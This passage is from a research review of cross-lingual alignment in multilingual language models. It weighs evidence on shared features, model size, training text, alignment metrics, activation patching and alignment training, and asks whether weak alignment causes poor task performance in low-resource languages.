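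After the change, word translation improved, especially for Polish, Russian, Finnish and Estonian. Körner and colleagues also checked the answers by hand and found that exact matches became more common while synonyms did not, as if the concepts had become more specific. They suggest that these changes came from the new translated text, which connects these languages directly to one another, and that a fairly small amount of it could help low-resource languages.

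This reading is plausible, but the new mixture also had less English and nearly four times the share of high-quality text. Translated text also gives the model practice at the task Körner and colleagues tested it on. Leino and Tiedemann found that translated text hardly changed the final alignment, but their models had plenty of Finnish. Translated text may help only when the model has little text in a language, or it may mainly improve how well the model writes that language. Repeating EuroLLM's last training phase several times, with only one of the changes each time, would separate these explanations.

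The EuroLLM results cover only nouns in a small model. Körner and colleagues repeated part of the work on Apertus 8B, a Swiss multilingual model, and OLMo-2 7B, a model trained mostly on English text, and found signs of the same pattern.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) supports the link between the amount of training text and feature sharing in another model, BLOOM-1B, which is small and multilingual. The study uses a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary trained on several snapshots of a model at once. For each language, the researchers picked the ten features with the largest estimated effect on the model's answers in grammar tests, then counted how many the languages shared. The overlap grew during training, and was highest among English, French, Spanish and Portuguese and lower for Arabic and Hindi. In a comparison of the snapshots at 55 billion and 341 billion tokens, Arabic shared more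 features with other languages than Hindi did, although Hindi is related to English and Arabic is not. The researchers suggest this is because Arabic made up 5% of the training text and Hindi only 2%. Two languages are too few to establish this, and both use different scripts from the four better-aligned languages.

### Shared features in a larger Claude model

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model does. The researchers ran paragraphs and their translations through both models, then divided the number of features active in both versions of a paragraph by the number active in either. The difference between the models was especially large for languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese.

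The test covered English, French and Chinese, all among the best-resourced languages. It suggests that a larger model can overcome differences in script when it has plenty of text in both languages, but it offers no evidence about Amharic or Marathi. Anthropic has not published the sizes of the two models, and each needed its own dictionary, so a better dictionary for the larger model could account for some of the increase.

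Harrasse and colleagues found no shared layers in their four-layer models, which also suggests that size matters. However, those models were trained on simple children's stories and the 12-layer models on web text, so depth is only one possible reason for the difference. The 12-layer models made reasonable predictions in Arabic even when it made up only 2.5% of the training text and English made up 90%.

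### Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters

The Llama 3.1 models allow a cleaner comparison of sizes because Meta trained them on the same text. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* repeats its word-translation test on Llama 3.1 70B with four language pairs. The 70B model found the right concept in its earlier layers about as often as the 8B model did, but it gave the right final answer more often for every pair. A smaller share of its failures therefore came from not expressing a correctly found concept in the target language, though that share remained high.

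On this evidence, nine times as many parameters improved a model's ability to write a language more than its ability to understand it. The researchers call the result preliminary, and they may also have missed some concepts that the larger model had found. In the main experiment they read only the last ten layers of each model, which is almost a third of the 8B model but only an eighth of the 70B model's 80 layers. In Llama 2 70B, Wendler and colleagues saw English words give way to Chinese at layer 71. If the repeat also used only the last ten layers, the researchers may have started reading after many concepts had already turned into words of the target language.

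Reading tests suggest that size does help understanding. Kargaran and colleagues gave both models Belebele and a multilingual version of the knowledge test MMLU, in which models only choose among four answers. For the 70B model they used the first 500 MMLU questions. The table also gives the gap in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, which treats a rise from 50% to 73% as equal to one from 90% to 96%:

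| Test | Model | English | Other languages (average) | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | 8B | 87.7% | 57.1% | 31 | 1.68 |
| | 70B | 94.6% | 76.8% | 18 | 1.66 |
| MMLU | 8B | 63.2% | 47.2% | 16 | 0.65 |
| | 70B | 77.0% | 63.8% | 13 | 0.64 |

The gap in percentage points between English and the other languages on Belebele shrank by more than 40%, but the gap in log-odds hardly changed. The larger model improved by about the same amount in log-odds in English as in the other languages, and the gap in points narrowed mostly because English had little room to rise. After a correction for guessing, the log-odds gap falls by roughly a tenth on Belebele and a sixth on MMLU, so size may have helped the other languages slightly more.

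Both ways of measuring are legitimate. People who want to use the model in Urdu will care that it now gets more answers right, but those asking whether it treats Urdu more like English will find little change. These figures are averages over many languages, however, and some of those languages may have gained nothing. They are also test scores, which depend on both general reasoning and how well the model represents each language.

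### How much text a larger model can replace

*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) estimates an exchange rate between parameters and text. It uses school maths problems in high- and low-resource languages and fits a statistical model to the share of correct answers $p$. Leaving out the other terms, the relationship is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \dots + 0.99\,\log_2 N + 0.25\,\log_2 W_\ell$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $W_\ell$ is the number of pages in the language in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Doubling the number of parameters adds 0.99 to the log-odds, which would raise a score of 50% to about 73%. Doubling the web text adds 0.25, which would raise it to about 56%. Doubling the model's size therefore has about the same effect as doubling the text four times, or having some 15 times as many pages. For Marathi, a model must be an estimated three times as large to reach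 an equivalent score. By the same ratio, achieving this with more text instead would take nearly 80 times as much Marathi on the web.

A larger model may not narrow the gap between English and Marathi, even though tripling a model's size is more feasible than writing 80 times as much Marathi text. The size term is the same for every language, and if the effect of size does not depend on the amount of text, a larger model gains as much in English as in Marathi and the gap in log-odds stays the same. The Llama 3.1 scores roughly follow this pattern. Part of the size effect is probably better arithmetic, which would help in any language the model can read and needn't change how it represents Marathi.

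The formula also cannot hold for a language that the model has hardly seen. The clearest example comes from a system that matches images with text, rather than from a language model. *Language-Conditioned Visual Grounding with CLIP Multilingual* (2026) tests how well a smaller and a larger version of this system locate objects in driving scenes from labels in several languages. The larger version did better with Arabic and Chinese, which are common in its training data, slightly worse with Spanish, German and Italian, and worse with Basque and Luxembourgish, which are rare in that data. The two versions also process images differently, so the size of the text component may not explain all of these results. Understanding an object label also requires much less than understanding a sentence.

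Text in a related language can partly make up for a shortage of training text, as Mandarin probably did for Cantonese in EuroLLM. Basque has no known relatives, so a model can learn it only from Basque text.

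## Whether weak alignment causes poor task performance

Models tend to score badly in the languages they align badly with English. Weak alignment may cause the low scores, but a shortage of training text could cause both the weak alignment and the low scores. Copying hidden states from English runs into failed runs in other languages corrects many wrong answers, which suggests that something in the middle layers contributes to the errors. But training models to align languages better raised test scores only slightly. Weak alignment is probably one cause among several, and nearly all the direct evidence comes from languages with plenty of text.

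### Correlations between alignment and test scores

Kargaran and colleagues designed MEXA to estimate how well a model handles a language that has no test. To check it, they compared MEXA scores with accuracy on three multiple-choice tests (Belebele, multilingual MMLU and a multilingual version of the science test ARC) for nine models. The average correlation across languages was 0.90, so MEXA accounts for roughly four fifths of the variation in accuracy between languages. Raw cosine similarity predicted accuracy less well.

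The reported correlation may be slightly too high. Kargaran and colleagues tried several ways of forming sentence vectors and combining layers, and adopted the combination that worked best. Belebele also takes its passages from FLORES-200, so poor translations into a language could lower both that language's MEXA score and its reading score. Neither problem is likely to explain most of such a strong correlation.

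Liu and Niehues found a similar link in slot filling, a task in which the model labels parts of a request, such as a date or a place, with one of 60 types. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 on five high-resource languages and tested them on 25 others. In both models, languages with higher retrieval accuracy in the middle layers before this training tended to have higher slot-filling scores after it, and the correlation was statistically significant (p < 0.01).

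### How scarce text could explain both

A model that has read little Amharic has had few chances to learn what Amharic words mean. Its hidden states for Amharic sentences will poorly match those for the same sentences in English, and it will misread Amharic questions. Both would happen even if the model never used the similarity between Amharic and English hidden states.

Let $A$ be a language's alignment, $S$ its test score and $T$ the amount of training text, on a suitable scale. If text is the only thing that links alignment to scores, their correlation is the product of their correlations with text:

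$$r_{AS}=r_{AT}\,r_{ST}$$

If text correlates at 0.95 with each of them, alignment and scores will correlate at 0.90, the value that Kargaran and colleagues found, without either affecting the other. The partial correlation measures what remains after taking text into account:

$$r_{AS\cdot T}=\frac{r_{AS}-r_{AT}\,r_{ST}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AT}^2)(1-r_{ST}^2)}}$$

If alignment and task score correlate at $r_{AS}=0.90$, their partial correlation controlling for the amount of training text is about zero when text correlates at 0.95 with both, and 0.47 when text correlates at 0.90 with both. Small errors in measuring the amount of text would therefore change the conclusion. For most of the nine models, researchers don't know how much text in each language the developers used, so they cannot control for it with any confidence.

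Like a shortage of training text, a vocabulary with few tokens for a language, an unusual script or a grammar very different from English could each both weaken the language's alignment and lower task performance.

### Alignment question by question

Comparing questions within one language avoids most of these problems, because the amount of text, the script and the grammar are the same for every question. *Can you map it to English?* takes this approach with Llama 3.1 8B and three multilingual tests: Belebele, XStoryCloze (choosing the ending of a short story) and XCOPA (common-sense reasoning). For each language, the researchers kept only the questions the model answered correctly in English, then compared those it also got right in that language (transfer success) with those it got wrong (transfer failure).

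They measured alignment with the Discriminative Alignment Index, or DALI. One XStoryCloze question is about a medical student who fails a test by one point and keeps studying, and the model must choose between two endings: she gives up, or she later passes. The researchers joined the story to each ending, in English and in Hindi, and took the hidden state of the last token of each version. Let $c_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between the English version with ending $i$ and the Hindi version with ending $j$. DALI is 1 if

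$$c_{ii}>c_{ij}\quad\text{for every } i \text{ and every } j\neq i$$

and 0 otherwise. The English story in which the student gives up must be closer to the Hindi story in which she gives up than to the one in which she passes, and the same must hold for the other ending.

With only two endings, random cosines would meet both conditions about a quarter of the time. The researchers therefore added a stricter version, in which each ending must also be closer to its translation than to the other ending in the same language. At layer 14, 92.9% of the Hindi XStoryCloze questions passed the ordinary version and 64.9% passed the strict one. The question about the medical student passed only the ordinary version, and the model answered it wrongly in Hindi. For a third measure, the researchers applied MEXA to the questions without the answers.

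The researchers used the layer with the highest alignment for each measure. Eleven combinations of language and test, with three measures each, gave 33 comparisons. Alignment was higher for the transfer successes in 30 of them, but the difference was statistically significant in only 8. One or two would be significant by chance if alignment made no difference, but the comparisons are not independent, because all three measures use the same questions. The link between alignment and correct answers within a language is therefore probably real but modest. The results were similar in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B and in Aya 23 8B.

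Keeping only the questions that the model answers correctly in English removes those that are too hard for it in any language, but a rare word or a bad translation in the Hindi version could still cause both low alignment and a wrong answer.

### Copying English states into failed runs

The researchers therefore also used activation patching. They made the questions multiple-choice, so the model had to answer with a letter. They then copied the state of either the last prompt token or the one before it from the successful English run into the failed run, layer by layer.

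A copied state could correct the answer just by carrying the right letter, so as a control the researchers also copied states from unrelated English questions with the same answer letter.

On Belebele, Llama 3.1 8B answered 80.3% of the questions correctly in English and 69.3% in Italian, and it answered 148 questions correctly only in English. Copying the state of the second-to-last token from the English run into the Italian run had little effect up to layer 13, but at layer 14 it corrected 102 of these 148 failures (68.9%). That was 61 more questions (41.2 percentage points) than copying the state from unrelated questions corrected. The effect faded in the late layers, because the model had already computed its answer and changing this token's state could no longer alter it.

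With the last token, corrections rose sharply from layer 16 and reached nearly 100% in the final layer. The final-layer result is trivial because copying the final hidden state also copies the English answer. The researchers found the same general pattern in the other languages. In French, they also checked how the probability was spread over the answers and found that the model was more certain of its corrected answers when the state came from the matching question.

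They conclude that misalignment in the middle layers is primarily responsible for wrong answers in languages other than English. The experiment shows only that the failed Italian runs lacked question-specific information that the English run already had by layer 14, not that the distance between the Italian and English states caused the failures. By that layer, the English state may encode which option is right as well as a correct reading of the question, so copying it would correct a failure whether the Italian run had misread a word, lacked some piece of knowledge or reasoned badly. Qian and Scherrer's patching experiment on Belebele has the same limitation.

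A useful further control would be to use states from an Italian paraphrase that the model answers correctly. If these corrected as many answers as the English states, the failed runs would have needed only a correct representation of the question, whether or not it resembled the English one.

The patching experiments covered French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai, all of which Meta officially supports in Llama 3.1. Only Thai is low-resource under the NLLB rule, and about 95% of Thai sentences match their English versions under MEXA in this model. The experiments therefore provide no evidence about languages such as Amharic, for which the match rate is 5%.

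### Training a model to align languages

If weak alignment causes poor scores, improving it should raise them. Liu and Niehues tested this by adding an alignment objective to ordinary training on slot filling. For a sentence $s$ and its translation $t$ in a batch $B$, the objective is to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}=-\log\frac{\exp(\text{sim}(h_s,h_t))}{\sum_{v\in B}\exp(\text{sim}(h_s,h_v))}$$

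Here $h$ is the average hidden state of a sentence in the model's middle layer, and $\text{sim}$ is cosine similarity. The loss is small when a sentence is much closer to its translation than to the other sentences in the batch. Training alternated between this objective and slot filling. The task data were in English, Arabic, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. The alignment data paired English with the five languages in which an earlier model had been weakest at the task: Welsh, Javanese, Japanese, Swahili and Tagalog. A few hundred sentence pairs were enough for the lower-resource languages.

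The slot-filling scores in the table are F1 scores out of 100. The five aligned languages are among the 15 that had no task data.

| | Llama 3, task only | Llama 3, with alignment | Qwen 2.5, task only | Qwen 2.5, with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval accuracy, 20 languages | 39.4% | 73.2% | 20.9% | 20.5% |
| F1, five languages with task data | 76.6 | 77.0 | 76.3 | 77.0 |
| F1, 15 languages without task data | 60.2 | 61.7 | 53.5 | 55.3 |
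| F1, five aligned languages | 51.7 | 55.5 | 41.6 | 46.5 |

In Llama 3, retrieval accuracy nearly doubled, but the gap in F1 between the languages with and without task data shrank only from 16.4 to 15.3 points. In Qwen 2.5, retrieval accuracy did not improve, yet F1 rose by slightly more than in Llama 3. So the rise in retrieval accuracy was not enough to produce a large gain in F1, and a small gain was possible without it.

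Most of the gain in Llama 3 came from the five aligned languages, while the other ten improved by 0.4 points on average. Part of this gain may come from the extra sentences in those five languages rather than from alignment. Training another model on the same sentences without the alignment objective would show how much.

Applying the objective to the last layer changed alignment mainly in that layer. Average F1 in the 15 languages was still 62.0, slightly above the 61.7 for the middle layer, but the gains were less even across languages. Applying it to layer 8 lowered F1 to 58.0. For machine translation, the middle layer did best. Aligning that layer improved translation from English into languages without task data by 1.1 COMET points and translation in the other direction by only 0.2, although a shared concept space should help a model read a language at least as much as write it.

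Liu and Niehues got a better result when they aligned all 19 other languages with English. F1 in the 15 languages reached 63.6, 3.4 points above training on the task alone. Alignment training therefore helped, but a gap of 13.9 points remained even in this favourable case. Sin and colleagues had less success training Gemma-2-2B. Their training strengthened Malayalam features by almost 90%, but scores fell on two of three Malayalam tests.

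### When the two objectives do not pull together

One reason for such small gains is that changes that improve alignment may be largely irrelevant to the task. Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026), in *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, tested this in the encoder XLM-R. They trained it on parallel sentences in four language pairs (German–English, English–Kazakh, Japanese–Kazakh and Korean–Kazakh), using every combination of three objectives: aligning sentences, aligning tokens and filling in missing words. They then trained the resulting models on English data for two tasks, identifying each word's part of speech and sorting sentences by topic, and tested them in nine languages.

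Alignment generally improved, but its effect on task scores depended on how the model was trained on the task. When the whole model was updated, sentence alignment hardly changed topic classification accuracy, which stayed close to 88%. When the model was frozen and only a simple classifier on top of it was trained, sentence alignment raised accuracy from 72% by 10 to 15 points. The classifier learns from English hidden states, so it can work in Kazakh only if Kazakh sentences on the same topic have similar hidden states. Aligning only tokens lowered the frozen models' topic classification accuracy by 6 to 20 points.

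To explain the results, Veitsman and colleagues compared gradients, the directions in which each objective changes the model's weights. A small training step of size $\eta$ on the alignment objective changes the loss on the task by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{task}}\approx-\eta\; g_{\text{task}}\cdot g_{\text{align}}$$

where $g_{\text{task}}$ and $g_{\text{align}}$ are the gradients of the two losses. The two gradients were often nearly perpendicular, so their product was close to zero and a step towards better alignment neither helped nor harmed the task. This was most common when one objective concerned whole sentences and the other single tokens. Slot filling also labels individual words, while Liu and Niehues aligned averages over whole sentences, so the same mismatch may have limited their gains. They did not compare gradients in this way.

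XLM-R is much smaller than current language models and does not write text, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

### Better tokenisers, better alignment, unchanged transfer

Researchers can also raise alignment without training for it. Von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026), in *Alignment without Transfer*, trained 39 models with a billion parameters each and varied only the tokeniser. Some models learned one language, and others learned English and either German, French, Arabic or Chinese. Every tokeniser had 64,000 tokens and covered 419, 20 or five languages, or only the model's two. The fewer languages a tokeniser covered, the more tokens it had for each and the less it broke up their words.

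Models whose tokenisers covered fewer languages generally had higher MEXA alignment scores in layers 0 to 8. For English and German, the score first reached 0.90 at layer 13 of 16 with the 419-language tokeniser and at layer 10 with the two-language one. These models also shared more knowledge between languages. In the French and Arabic models, disabling the neurons used to recall a fact in one language impaired recall of the same fact in the other more when the tokeniser covered fewer languages.

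Von Rad and colleagues then measured how much a language gained from being trained alongside English. They compared the bilingual model's prediction loss $L^{\text{bi}}$ with the loss $L^{\text{mono}}$ of a model that had seen the same amount of text in that language and no English:

$$\text{transfer}=\frac{L^{\text{mono}}-L^{\text{bi}}}{L^{\text{mono}}}$$

Positive transfer means that English helped. Averaged over the four languages, transfer was between −0.2% and −0.7% for all four tokenisers, and the differences between tokenisers were not statistically significant (p = 0.42). English helped French the most, had about no effect on German, and made results slightly worse for Arabic and Chinese.

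Yet the bilingual models with better tokenisers predicted text better in every language pair. The tokeniser was a common cause of better alignment and better performance, although the languages did not help each other any more than before. From these models' alignment and prediction scores alone, better alignment would have seemed to improve performance. Alignment remained higher when von Rad and colleagues statistically held model quality constant, so the higher alignment was not merely a by-product of better models.

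The experiment by von Rad and colleagues is limited as evidence about low-resource languages because they trained models only on high-resource ones. They compared the models after about 11 billion tokens of training in each language. With that much text in a language, a model gains little from drawing on English, but doing so might help much more with Amharic or Zulu. Alignment in layers 9 to 15, where similarity usually matters most, was already high with every tokeniser, so the experiment hardly changed it there. They also trained only one model per setting.

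### A small model in which alignment decides transfer

Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) make the clearest case for alignment in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, using a setting much simpler than language. They trained small models on arithmetic with the numbers 0 to 112, where sums wrap around as on a clock. Each model learned the same arithmetic in two artificial languages that shared no tokens.

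Addition alone is not enough to match the numbers in one language to those in the other. Replacing every number in one language with three times its value keeps all the sums correct, because $3a+3b=3(a+b)$. There are 12,656 such relabellings. Subtraction identifies zero, since $a-a=0$ for every $a$. Learning to pick the larger of two numbers as well as to add identifies every number, because picking the larger depends on their order.

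After this training, Riemenschneider and Frank trained the models further to recognise in one language whether a result was 0, or whether it was 1, and tested them in the other. Guessing would score 50%. The cosines compare the hidden states for the same number in the two languages, averaged over 20 models:

| Operations learned | Cosine for zero | Cosine for other numbers | Accuracy, "is it 0?" | Accuracy, "is it 1?" |
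|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.05 | 0.02 | 49% | 49% |
| Addition and subtraction | 0.79 | 0.03 | 81% | 52% |
| Addition and larger number | 0.88 | 0.84 | 78% | 77% |

The models in the middle row transferred the skill for zero, which was aligned, but not for one, which was not. Both questions were equally easy and the amount of training data was the same, so scarce data cannot explain the difference. In all three rows, the two languages used nearly the same directions of the hidden-state space, so a shared space was not enough for transfer unless the individual meanings lined up.

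The task resembles the frozen-classifier experiment with XLM-R, because a classifier trained on one language's hidden states has to work on the other's. A language model answering a question in Swahili does not depend on alignment in the same way, since it may have learned from Swahili text how to answer. Riemenschneider and Frank expect lower-resource languages to align less reliably, because the training text in those languages may contain too little evidence about how things relate to one another, but they did not test this.

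### Whether the middle layers must stay in one language

The logit lens finds words in a model's middle layers. If the model works best when these words stay in the language it knows best, disturbing that language should lower its scores. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) tested this with Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and the Japanese–English model LLM-jp-3. The researchers asked the models to translate words or answer short questions about geography and culture. Before each question, they inserted passages about a region's culture in English, Japanese or Chinese, followed by an instruction to act as if the model were in that region. The passages filled between 20% and 100% of the maximum input length.

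They then scored how consistently the later layers used one language, and correlated the scores with accuracy. In LLM-jp-3, accuracy mostly fell as the layers became less consistent, as the researchers had expected. In Gemma 3, several correlations were in the opposite direction. When it answered English questions after English passages, its accuracy fell from 29% to 12% as the passages grew longer, although its middle layers stayed in English and were equally consistent throughout. The researchers conclude that a model does not always need a consistent internal language to do well.

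This is weak evidence either way. Each correlation rests on five passage lengths, and longer passages can lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to language. Accuracy was close to zero in many settings. The steadiness score does not compare translations, so a model could keep to English throughout and still represent a Swahili sentence badly. English, Japanese and Chinese are also all high-resource languages.

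### Adding English features to reasoning in other languages

The feature transfer experiments of Song and colleagues come closer to low-resource languages. Their main measure is the share of the gap to English that a model recovered when they strengthened features from its successful English solutions:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{steered score}-\text{original score}}{\text{English score}-\text{original score}}$$

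| Model and test | Thai | Korean | Vietnamese | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, harder maths | 11% | 42% | 41% | – |
| Gemma 2 9B, school maths | 36% | 15% | – | 26% |
| Gemma 2 9B, psychology | 2% | 14% | 10% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, harder maths | 23% | 19% | 29% | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B, school maths | 11% | 3% | – | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, psychology | 11% | 9% | 35% | 5% |

Song and colleagues summarise their results as a recovery of 25 to 33%, but those figures are Gemma's averages on the two maths tests. In Swahili, recovery was about 5% in three of the four tests. The exception was Gemma on school maths, a test it already did fairly well on in Swahili.

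Some evidence suggests that the features matter for reasoning. Of the 28 features chosen for Korean, 25 were active in both English and Korean, typically more weakly in Korean. When Song and colleagues suppressed the features in English, accuracy on the harder maths problems fell from 56.9% to between 50.2% and 54.0%, depending on which language's set they suppressed. Suppressing random features lowered it only to about 55%. For the Thai set, though, the difference from random features was about one point, or three or four problems out of 311.

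One proposed explanation for part of the gap is that the model has the necessary computations but does not activate them strongly enough. This fits Gemma's results in Korean better than Qwen2.5's results in Swahili, where it could solve few of the problems. Strengthening the computations that work in English helps little if the model cannot understand the Swahili question, and Qwen2.5 also has to write its reasoning in Swahili.

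### Cause, symptom or one cause among several

Weak alignment seems to be one of several causes of poor task performance, and how much it matters depends on the task and the language. It does not seem to be the main cause, because Llama 3 gained only 1.5 points in slot filling after its retrieval accuracy almost doubled. But it also seems to be more than a symptom of how well the model knows a language, because changing alignment determined what transferred in the arithmetic models and raised accuracy for the frozen version of XLM-R. In fact-checking experiments, Ahmad and colleagues closed about three quarters of the gap to English by shifting and rotating the hidden states of well-resourced languages.

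Retrieval accuracy may also be a poor measure of the alignment that tasks require. A sentence can be closer to its translation than to 996 unrelated sentences while the model still confuses who did what to whom. Training can raise retrieval accuracy without making representations precise enough for slot filling or reading questions, so the small gains from alignment training are clearer evidence against retrieval as a training target than against the importance of alignment.

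Some failures would also remain even if the middle layers aligned better with English. For example, Llama 3.1 often represents the right concept but then fails to produce the Marathi word for it.

The remaining failures can occur because information is in the wrong place in the model or because it is missing. The fact-checking correction was the same for every claim in a language, so it could not add information about a particular claim. Its success means that the hidden states already contained much of what the model needed, but in a position where the later layers could not use it well. Weak alignment is a cause of failure in that case. Copying the English state of the same question, as in the Italian experiment, adds information about that question and can succeed even if the original hidden states held nothing useful about it. Low alignment may then be only a symptom of the model having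 learned too little of the language.

Researchers could separate the two in languages such as Amharic, Sinhala and Zulu, using Llama 3.1 8B and Belebele, which requires no writing:

1. Fit one shift and rotation per language on parallel sentences that have nothing to do with the test, and apply it in the middle layers while the model answers. The rise in accuracy, compared with a correction fitted to wrongly matched sentences, estimates how much of the gap comes from misplaced information.
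2. In the questions that are still wrong, copy the English state of the same question, with unrelated questions as a control. Answers that only this step corrects depend on information that the corrected hidden states did not provide in a usable form.
3. Repeat both steps in Italian or French for comparison.

As text becomes scarcer, missing information probably explains more of the poor performance and weak alignment less. Gemma-2-2B scored only slightly above chance in Malayalam, and feature transfer recovered the least performance where models started from very low scores. These results come from different models and methods, and a correction has little to build on when scores are low, so they do not establish how much alignment affects performance in any low-resource language.
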